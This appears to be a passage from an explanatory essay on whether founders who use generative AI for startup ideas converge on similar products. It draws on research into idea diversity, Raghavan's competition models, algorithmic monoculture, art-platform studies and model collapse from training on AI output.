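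Founders could also make up for the correlation by generating more ideas, but they would need about 3,000 instead of 100. Terwiesch and colleagues report that an idea from a company's own staff costs tens to hundreds of dollars, so 3,000 would once have been too expensive. A chatbot can write them for almost nothing, though someone still has to pick the best one.

### What the calculation leaves out

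The r in the formula is the correlation between the qualities of ideas, and ideas with similar content need not have correlated quality. Two study lamps with nearly identical descriptions can sell very differently if one has a poor battery. A budgeting app and a reusable bottle have very different descriptions, but both might fail if students have less money to spend. GPT-4's average cosine similarity of 0.414 therefore shouldn't be used as r. Estimating r would take data on the outcomes of many sets of ideas, and none of the studies described so far has measured it. In the college-products test, GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students' but still took most of the top places, so their higher average quality outweighed any correlation between them.

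AI could also narrow the spread of quality by making every idea competent and few of them remarkable. If the standard deviation fell by a fifth, the best of 100 independent ideas would drop from 2.51 to 2.01 of the old standard deviations above the mean. The bell curve may describe startups poorly, because a few very large successes can account for most of the total return. If so, losing the most unusual ideas would reduce returns by more than the formula implies.

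The formula also assumes that the founder can recognise the best idea. If founders' ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with the part of quality that differs between ideas, the gain from choosing is halved. The idea they pick from 100 independent ones then lies on average 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.89 for 100 ideas with r = 0.5, so AI has to raise the mean by only 0.37 standard deviations to break even. Founders who are poor judges of ideas therefore gain more from a better average and lose less from reduced variety. This could apply to many people, since the students who used GPT-4 for a week were generally no better than the others at spotting their best idea. *Opportunity or Machine Hallucination*, in the Journal of Management Studies, argues that judgement has become the scarce resource now that chatbots can produce venture ideas at negligible cost.

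A founder loses nothing by dropping an idea from a list. But if a hundred founders each build one product and ninety fail, the economy benefits from the best products, while the ninety founders lose their savings and perhaps two years of work. The quality of the average idea therefore matters more to the economy as a whole than to one founder with a list.

Finally, in the formula, an idea's value doesn't depend on how many founders pursue it. A desk organiser that would earn $100,000 for one founder may earn very little for each founder if fifty sell it.

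### A social dilemma among founders

Doshi and Hauser warn that individual gains from AI could add up to a collective loss. Writers who learn that readers prefer AI-inspired stories have a reason to use AI more, which would make stories more alike and could cause a "downward spiral" in collective novelty. In their experiment, stories written with AI ideas got better ratings and resembled one another more. But writers lost nothing when others wrote similar stories, because their pay didn't depend on it and readers judged each story separately. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when similarity costs them money.

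Raghavan (2024) adds that cost in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*. In his simplest example, two producers choose between two products without knowing each other's choice. Suppose 300 customers want the first product and 200 want the second, and producers who choose the same product split its customers equally. If both always chose the popular product, each would get 150 customers, but either could get 200 by switching. They therefore settle on choosing the popular product 80% of the time, which gives each an average of 180 customers.

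Both would do better if they chose the popular product only 60% of the time, which would give each an average of 190 customers. But that arrangement isn't stable, because either producer could switch to choosing the popular product every time and average 210, while the other fell to 170. If both switch, they end up back at 180. Each has a reason to switch because some of the customers it would gain come from its rival, which helps the producer that switches without adding to the total number of people served.

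The loss in this example is only about 5%. If the producers could talk to each other, they could each take a different product and serve all 500 customers, compared with an average of 360 when they settle at 80%. Founders who have never met cannot do this, so here they lose many more customers to lack of coordination than to temptation.

### Competition among people who use the same tool

Raghavan extends the example to a game with any number of producers and products, and makes three main assumptions. All the producers want the same thing from the tool, such as a product that sells. The more producers make the same product, the less each of them earns from it. The tool ranks possible answers in the same order however a producer words the request. Producers can change how widely the tool draws from its ranking, for example by changing the temperature, but they can't move an answer up the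 list.

The last assumption makes sharing a tool harmful. Suppose a chatbot ranks a good idea first, a worthless one second and another good idea third. A founder who wants the third idea to come up more often can't make it more likely than the worthless one. At best, the founder can make the two equally likely, so half of the attempts to avoid the first idea produce something useless.

Under these assumptions, Raghavan proves that products become more varied when there are more producers or a heavier penalty for similarity. But producers still choose less variety than would be best for them as a group, except in a market where only a unique product earns anything. In that market, each producer's best choice is also best for the group, because making the same product as a rival wins no customers. Raghavan also proves that when all producers follow their own interest, the total value is at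 least half of the best possible total.

He tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players must name, say, a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. In his version, players who gave the same answer shared the point. Software played 25 rounds with six small open models, and players could vary only the temperature. As the number of players grew, the temperature that suited each player rose, but it never exceeded the one that would have been best for the group.

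Which model was best also depended on the number of players. With one player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi 3.5. With more players, Phi 3.5 did better because it had more distinct valid answers. When players could choose between the two, most chose Phi 3.5 once there was enough competition. A founder who picks a chatbot because it tops a ranking may be picking one with fewer distinct good ideas.

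In a second test, competitors chose among four image generators to produce an app icon from a written description, and the customer took the icon closest to the real one. The icons became more varied with more competitors, though still less varied than would have been best. Customers lost very little, because the closest icon was almost as close as it would have been under the best arrangement.

Raghavan concludes that AI-driven sameness is unlikely to last where markets reward novelty. That is reasonable for founders who know what their rivals are likely to make. But the players in his model know how much each product is worth and how many competitors they face, while a founder with a new chatbot idea knows neither. Founders who ignore their effect on rivals, like those in the study of American startup niches, would converge more than his players do.

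The assumption of a fixed ranking errs in the other direction. Raghavan tried 11 prompts on the six models and found that changing the prompt altered the ranking much less than changing the model. But he notes that detailed prompts and personal information could make a bigger difference, and the experiments with personas and human needs support this. A nurse who describes a problem on her ward is probably drawing from a different ranking.

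### A loss without any duplicates

Relying on the same adviser can harm founders even if no two of them pursue the same idea. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

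An invented example applies their reasoning to founders. Two founders choose among three ideas, only one of which will succeed, and the second to choose cannot take the first founder's idea. A founder's own judgement ranks the good idea first 50% of the time, second 30% and third 20%. A chatbot ranks it first 55% of the time, second 25% and third 20%, but it gives both founders the same list.

| How the founders choose | Each founder's chance of getting the good idea | Chance that one of them gets it |
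|---|---|---|
| Both use their own judgement | 41.3% | 82.5% |
| One uses the chatbot | 44.4% with the chatbot, 39.6% without | 84.0% |
| Both use the chatbot | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each founder does better with the chatbot, whether the other founder goes without it (44.4% against 41.3%) or uses it too (40.0% against 39.6%). So both use it, and both end up at 40.0%, below the 41.3% they would have had if neither did. The chatbot is a better guide than independent judgement for whoever chooses first. But when its top idea is wrong, a second founder who uses it takes the next idea on the same mistaken list, whereas one using independent judgement would reassess the remaining ideas.

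Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower. They prove it can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must on average be better than its second choice. Second, a firm that hires after its rival must do better when the rival's ranking is less accurate.

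These conditions hold for several common ways of describing errors in judgement, but not for all. Under the Plackett-Luce model, for example, sharing a ranking does no harm. For sharing to do harm, the algorithm must also be only slightly more accurate than the firms' own judgement. If it is much more accurate, everyone gains from using it.

The losses in their examples are small. In one, total value is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm gets about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They point out that a loss this small could persist without anyone noticing.

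Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that for any number of firms and sources of advice, the total value is at least half of what the best arrangement would give. The proof divides the candidates whom firms would hire under the best arrangement into two groups. Some are hired by another firm anyway, so their value still counts in the total. The rest were still available when the firm that should have hired them made its choice. That firm could have used the advice it would follow under the best arrangement and done at least as well on average, so the choice it preferred must be worth at least as much to it. The actual total is therefore at least as large as the value of either group, and one of the groups must make up at least half of the best possible total.

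The result, which Kleinberg and colleagues call reassuring, rules out a collapse, but a guarantee of one-half still allows a large loss. The guarantee also requires that the advice be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If advisers can be badly biased, the loss has no limit. For founders, such bias might arise if models consistently underrated a certain kind of idea.

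The guarantee also takes the pool of candidates as given. Job applicants exist whether or not an algorithm ranks them well, but a business idea exists only if someone thinks of it. If founders stop thinking of ideas because a chatbot supplies enough, the loss of those ideas appears in neither calculation. The result applies better to investors than to founders, because investors choose from an existing pool. In their conclusion, Kleinberg and Raghavan list budding entrepreneurs among the valuable options that decision-makers may overlook when they all rely on the same evaluation.

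### More founders and more attempts

The losses described so far come from comparing the same number of founders with and without a shared adviser. But AI also makes it easier to try more ideas, which can raise collective novelty even if the average idea becomes less novel. The clearest evidence comes from the online art platform mentioned at the start, where *Who Expands the Human Creative Frontier with Generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025) compared people who adopted AI with similar people who did not. It found that, at first, a small group of adopters contributed more novel work in total because they made many more pieces, although a smaller share of their pieces was novel.

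The number of novel products rises only if total output grows by a larger factor than the novel share falls. If 20% of products used to be novel and AI reduces this to 12%, founders must launch two-thirds more products to keep the number of novel ones the same. In the rough estimate for Product Hunt, the number of distinctive launches grew while their share fell.

*One Tool, One Taste?* reports that the art study's gains came from higher output alone, with no sign that people and AI achieved anything extra by working together. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), which examines how people keep AI agents' output novel, summarises the art study as finding that novelty rose among people who actively explored and filtered the AI's output, while passive users gained nothing. An influx of founders who accept the AI's first suggestion might therefore add many launches but little novelty.

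Extra attempts also improve the best idea less than they increase the number of novel ones. In the formula above, going from 100 to 200 ideas raises the best by only 0.24 standard deviations, enough to offset a correlation of at most about 0.17. New founders could help more if they bring knowledge that earlier founders lacked, because their ideas would then be less correlated with everyone else's.

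New firms can also benefit the economy without being novel. Bena and colleagues found that the startups created in industries more exposed to generative AI were smaller, but that these industries paid higher wages and gained jobs overall, including in the occupations AI affects most.

### Why some crowding is useful

Several founders pursuing the same idea can be better than one, because most attempts fail. Suppose each founder has a 10% chance of making a product that works well. If ten founders try the same idea independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they try ten different ideas, they produce one good product on average. Spreading out is better unless the shared idea is worth more than about one and a half times as much as each of the others. AI's suggestions may sometimes be that much better. But founders who build with the same tool may also make the same mistakes,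 which would lower the chance that at least one of them succeeds.

Competition also benefits buyers, which founders' incomes don't reflect. When two founders sell the same product, they may have to cut their prices, and some of what they lose goes to their customers. Raghavan's measure of total value counts these price cuts as a transfer from sellers to buyers, not a loss to society.

Looking typical can help a founder. *One Tool, One Taste?* cites research by Landwehr and others which found that people prefer typical designs at first sight, and that such designs can sell better. Unusual designs gained the advantage only after people had seen them repeatedly. Few startups can show their product to the same person many times, so a familiar-looking website may be a sensible choice for each of them, even though it makes the web more uniform.

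### The anomalous ideas

All of these benefits come from pursuing ideas whose value people can already recognise. Hunt and Kurdoglu (2025), in *Font of innovation or algorithmic deforestation?*, worry about ideas whose value people cannot yet recognise. According to Lu and colleagues, the pair argue that generative AI can strengthen convergence by filtering out anomalous ideas and steering entrepreneurs towards similar opportunities.

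If they are right, the loss could be much larger than the few per cent in the examples above, because new markets can grow from ideas that look wrong by the standards of existing ones. Suppose an ordinary idea reliably earns its founder $1 million, while an anomalous one has a 1% chance of creating a market worth $300 million and otherwise earns nothing. A hundred founders with ordinary ideas would earn $100 million, and a hundred with anomalous ideas would earn $300 million on average. But 99 of every 100 founders with anomalous ideas would earn nothing. Most people have only one career and one set of savings, so they would sensibly choose the ordinary idea, and a chatbot that recommends it is giving them good advice.

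This is a different problem from crowding, and competition would not necessarily correct it. In Raghavan's game, founders leave a popular product because rivals have reduced its value, and they move to the next product they know is worth something. But nobody knows in advance whether an anomalous idea is worth anything. Surveys of buyers would not reveal its value either, because people rate products by the needs they already have. In the college-products study, students produced most of the ideas that people found novel but would not buy. Most of those were probably bad ideas, but an idea that could create a new market would have looked the same in the data.

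The argument is hard to test because nobody can count the markets that never came into being. There are also reasons to doubt it. Investors, employers and friends talked founders out of strange ideas long before chatbots existed. AI tools let a founder ignore them and build a first version in a weekend, and when an attempt takes little time and money, founders have more reason to try ideas that will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly. Hunt and Kurdoglu's concern is strongest where founders ask a chatbot to judge their ideas rather than help build them. If a hundred founders with odd ideas ask the same chatbot whether to go ahead, one mistaken standard could end all their ideas, whereas a hundred different friends would probably have encouraged a few.

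## How convergence can build up or fade over time

A launched product stays public, so other founders browse it for ideas, and developers may use its description to train a later model. If a chatbot leads more founders to sell desk organisers, the next founders see more desk organisers, and the next model learns from more descriptions of them and suggests them more often still. A founder can copy a launch the next day, but a model learns from it only when developers train a new version.

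### A loop with ten ideas

A made-up example shows how fast such a loop could run. Founders choose among ten product ideas. One starts with 28% of launches, and the other nine have 8% each. A model learns these shares but exaggerates the differences by squaring each share and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does the same to a single choice. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that low temperatures remove rare cases from a model's output, and that the loss carries over if developers train the next model on that output.

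In the first round, the leader's share rises from 28% to 0.28² / (0.28² + 9 × 0.08²), or 58%. The next founders launch in these proportions, the model learns the new shares, and the process repeats. In a second version, 30% of founders ignore the model and keep drawing from the original mix, so the leader's new share is 0.7 times the model's figure plus 0.3 times 28%.

| Round | Leader's share if everyone follows the model | Leader's share if 30% keep to the original mix |
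|---|---|---|
| Start | 28% | 28% |
| 1 | 58% | 49% |
| 2 | 94% | 71% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 77% |
| Later | almost 100% | about 78% |

The leading idea starts out 3.5 times as common as each rival. Each round squares that ratio, making the idea 12 times as common after one round and 150 times after two. The independent founders keep its share from rising above about 78%. At that point, two founders picked at random would have the same idea 61% of the time, up from 14% at the start.

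Squaring the shares matters most. If the model reproduced the shares exactly, nothing would change from round to round. If it raised them to the power of 1.2 instead of 2, and 30% of founders still ignored it, the leader would reach only 32% and 35% in the first two rounds and level off near 54%. With squaring, about 65% of founders would have to ignore the model to hold the leader to half of all launches.

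The example also assumes that nobody thinks of an eleventh idea or leaves a crowded market, though founders do both. The winning idea need not be good, since any early lead grows in the same way.

### People who copy what they see

People narrow their ideas by imitating each other even without AI. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked 844 volunteers for creative uses of everyday objects such as a tyre. The answers formed chains of 20, and each person first saw example ideas, including the latest ones from earlier participants. When all the examples came from people, the typical distance between ideas fell by 0.39 points per step on a 100-point scale, or about 7 points over a whole chain.

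That decline disappeared when many of the examples came from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). A few ChatGPT examples did not change the trend, and neither amount made individual ideas more creative. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the AI ideas partly reset the chain each time people began to settle on one theme.

This is good news for founders who merely come across AI ideas, but the experiment didn't let participants' answers influence the AI. The ChatGPT ideas came from outside the chain, so they kept adding new material. A model that had learned from the chain's answers would probably have offered more of the same. The volunteers also didn't choose what to ask ChatGPT.

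In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (2025), Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues let the AI respond to what others had made. Contributors were arranged in five-by-five grids, and in each of 25 rounds they each picked a neighbour's short story and elaborated on it. All the grids began with the same story. People filled one grid, GPT-4o filled another, and a third was half and half. The study involved 879 people.

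GPT-4o's stories began as the most varied but grew more alike, with diversity falling by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. They shifted towards space themes, with words such as "universe" and "cosmic". In the mixed grid, diversity rose by 0.098 and ended as the highest of the three. People tended to keep the man, the cat and the key, while GPT-4o often replaced them with something new, and this combination kept the stories from converging.

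The measure compares which words the stories share, so it may partly reflect GPT-4o's wider vocabulary. The mixed grid's stories were more varied, but readers rated them lower, at 2.33 out of 5 on average against 3.57 for GPT-4o's. Still, both experiments suggest that repeated use of AI doesn't have to narrow a group's ideas as long as people and AI keep drawing on different sources.

### Four million artworks

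The longest record of real creators' work comes from art. Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024) covers more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website. It compares about 5,800 artists known to have adopted image generators with other artists on the site, before and after adoption. The average adopter posted about seven extra works in the first month and fifteen in the next. Six months after adoption, 3% of views led to a "favourite", up from 2% before adoption.

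The works also grew more alike. Zhou and Lee measured novelty as a work's distance from other works, scoring subject matter and visual style separately. Average novelty fell on both measures in the months after adoption. The most novel works became more novel in subject matter, though this rise was only marginally significant. Even these works became less novel in visual style.

Zhou and Lee warn that models trained on a stock of generic work could produce more of it in a "self-reinforcing cycle". Their data fit the early stage of such a cycle but don't show the cycle itself, because they did not trace whether later works copied earlier AI-made ones or whether new models were trained on them. They offer a simpler explanation for part of the decline. Artists could download customised versions of the generators that reliably produced a particular subject or style, and many people using the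 same versions would make similar pictures.

The follow-up study of novel art discussed earlier gives a reason to doubt that the narrowing reinforced itself. Zhou and colleagues tracked 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and mapped the outer edge of their ideas, meaning the works whose subjects differed most from everyone else's. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a free image generator that users could modify, the edge moved outwards faster for artists who used AI than for similar artists who didn't.

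New ideas also came from more people. Before image generators, the most prolific tenth of the artists who adopted AI made nearly 35% of these outermost works. Their share rose at first, then fell to about 23% by late 2023, while the equivalent share among artists who did not use AI stayed above 30%. The typical picture became less novel while the range of pictures kept growing. Founders may not be able to repeat this, because the artists' gains came from making far more works, and founders can't start companies as quickly as artists can make pictures.

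### Models that learn from AI output

The slower half of the loop happens through training. In 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, made widely known the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse as they are trained on earlier models' output. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia text, then trained a second model on the first one's output, a third on the second's, and so on. Each generation made more errors on real text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

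When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material disappears first, and this can happen even if no model favours what is common in its training text. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 product descriptions, one of which is for a water-bottle strap, and then writes 1,000 descriptions to train its successor. If each new description has a one in 1,000 chance of being for the strap, there is a 37% chance that none of them is, and the strap will be missing from the next model's training data. After five rounds, the chance that the strap has disappeared is about 73%, while a desk organiser that starts with 300 descriptions will almost certainly remain.

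However, performance declined only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues added a random 10% of the original data to each round of training. Like the 30% of independent founders in the example, this human-written text can bring back an idea that the model has lost.

Later researchers argued that replacing all the human text was unrealistic. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors rose with every round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. For simple linear models, they proved that errors can't grow without limit when data accumulates this way. The error added in each round shrinks in line with 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and these numbers never add up to more than π²/6, about 1.64. *Universality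 of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines how widely this result holds.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds mathematically that mixing in human data does not remove the damage unless the AI-made share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models are generally harmed more. The two results are compatible, since a model can be worse than one trained only on human text without continuing to get worse.

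Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the dispute to such differences in meaning. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. One image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who built it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse can be avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions of collapse depend on unrealistic conditions, but that the threat to rare material is real.

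Convergence among founders depends on whether models keep that rare material, and average error can stay low even when it is lost. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues added AI output to the original data in a test with pictures of faces, the pictures kept their quality and main variations but lost details such as glasses and accessories. The equivalent for products would be a model that still suggested every major category but no longer suggested the strap.

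Keeping the old data also gives only partial protection when a model exaggerates what is common. If the model in the ten-idea example learned from all past rounds, weighted equally, it would suggest the leading idea 58%, 83% and then 94% of the time. That idea would still take over, but in three rounds instead of two. Each round would add more of it to the data, and the original mix would make up a smaller share.

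None of these experiments used product ideas, and most used small models and few rounds. Developers also choose and filter their training text. So the experiments show how training on AI output could make suggestions narrower, but not whether it has done so in the chatbots that founders use.

### What pushes the other way

The simplest counterforce is that some people don't use the same tool. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* gives a formula for its effect. If a share x of people use one AI agent, then:

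average distance = (1 − x)² × (distance between two non-users) + x² × (distance between two users) + 2x(1 − x) × (distance between a user and a non-user)

The last term explains how AI can make a population's ideas more varied at first, then less varied as more people use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two non-users' ideas are 0.60 apart, two users' ideas are 0.50 apart, and a user's and a non-user's ideas are 0.65 apart. The average distance rises from 0.60 to about 0.61 when a quarter of people use the agent, because the agent brings in ideas the others wouldn't have had. It then falls to 0.50 when everyone uses the agent.

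The researchers fitted this formula to stories and scientific hypotheses that people had written with and without AI. As AI use spread, diversity fell less with a mix of five models and a range of personas than with a single model, and in several of the mixed cases it was highest when only some people used AI. The researchers simulated this spread by mixing finished pieces in different proportions, so nobody in the study reacted to what others had made. In a real market, founders who don't use AI could start once they see rivals do well with it.

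What a person adds at the start can last through several later AI steps. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), stories went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. The 333 participants did every stage for some stories and only one stage for others, and AI did the rest. Stories written entirely by AI were more creative but less varied than those written entirely by people. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the other stages, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones but more varied, and the extra variety lasted through all the later AI stages.

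Having a person revise the story also increased variety but lowered the creativity ratings. Having a person write the draft or review it made less difference. Li and colleagues noticed that the AI tended to keep and elaborate on whatever it received, whereas people more often cut or changed it. That tendency would help a nurse who brings a problem from her ward, because the AI would carry it through to the product, but it would also preserve a common idea that another chatbot had supplied. The participants were writing stories, though, and had no special knowledge to draw on, so founders who know a trade might gain more.

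In the ten-idea example, the leading idea keeps growing however crowded it becomes. Real founders lose customers to rivals, and in the competition model described earlier, this pushes producers towards more varied products. Zhou and Lee found a similar reward in art, where artists who used AI to explore more novel subjects tended to earn more favourites per view, though some who produced more unusual visual styles were penalised. These are correlations, and favourites are free, so the incentive for founders to be different could be stronger or weaker.

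Among the Y Combinator companies described earlier, the share that closely matched older ones fell back after Summer 2025. This is a sign that startups respond to crowding, but the share could also have fallen because Y Combinator lost interest in funding AI agents.

A new model can interrupt the loop by changing which idea leads. If the old model favoured desk organisers and the new one favours water bottles, the organisers' lead stops growing, although a new leader may then take over. Some newer models, though not all, also give more varied lists than GPT-4 did, which would weaken the exaggeration that drives the loop in this example.

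**New people.** Newcomers matter most if they bring ideas that nobody has had. Suppose the 30% of founders in the example who are independent each launch something new instead of drawing on the original ten ideas. The leading idea still ends up with about 70% of launches, so the market looks very concentrated. But three launches in ten are new in every round, so collective novelty keeps growing. Newcomers who ask the same chatbot for an idea speed up the leading idea's rise.

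Most newcomers on Product Hunt also don't seem to stay long enough to learn from a crowded market, since Kim and colleagues found that very few solo launches had a follow-up there within a year. If such founders don't try again, the reward for being different can influence later launches only through others who notice that they failed. Failures attract less attention than successes, which may be one reason Kim and colleagues expect new launches to become less distinctive.

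No published study appears to follow the same founders' ideas over years. Lu and colleagues reviewed research up to July 2026, and their evidence of more similar ideas comes from experiments, artists, and launches before and after ChatGPT. The month-long experiment with students found a small remaining similarity after they stopped using GPT-4, but it involved no products that others could copy. A study of founders would need to record what a chatbot suggested each time a person looked for an idea, what they launched, and what they tried next. If each new idea were closer to the chatbot's usual answers than the last, the loop would be increasing convergence, but if founders moved away from those answers after meeting too many rivals, competition would be reducing it.
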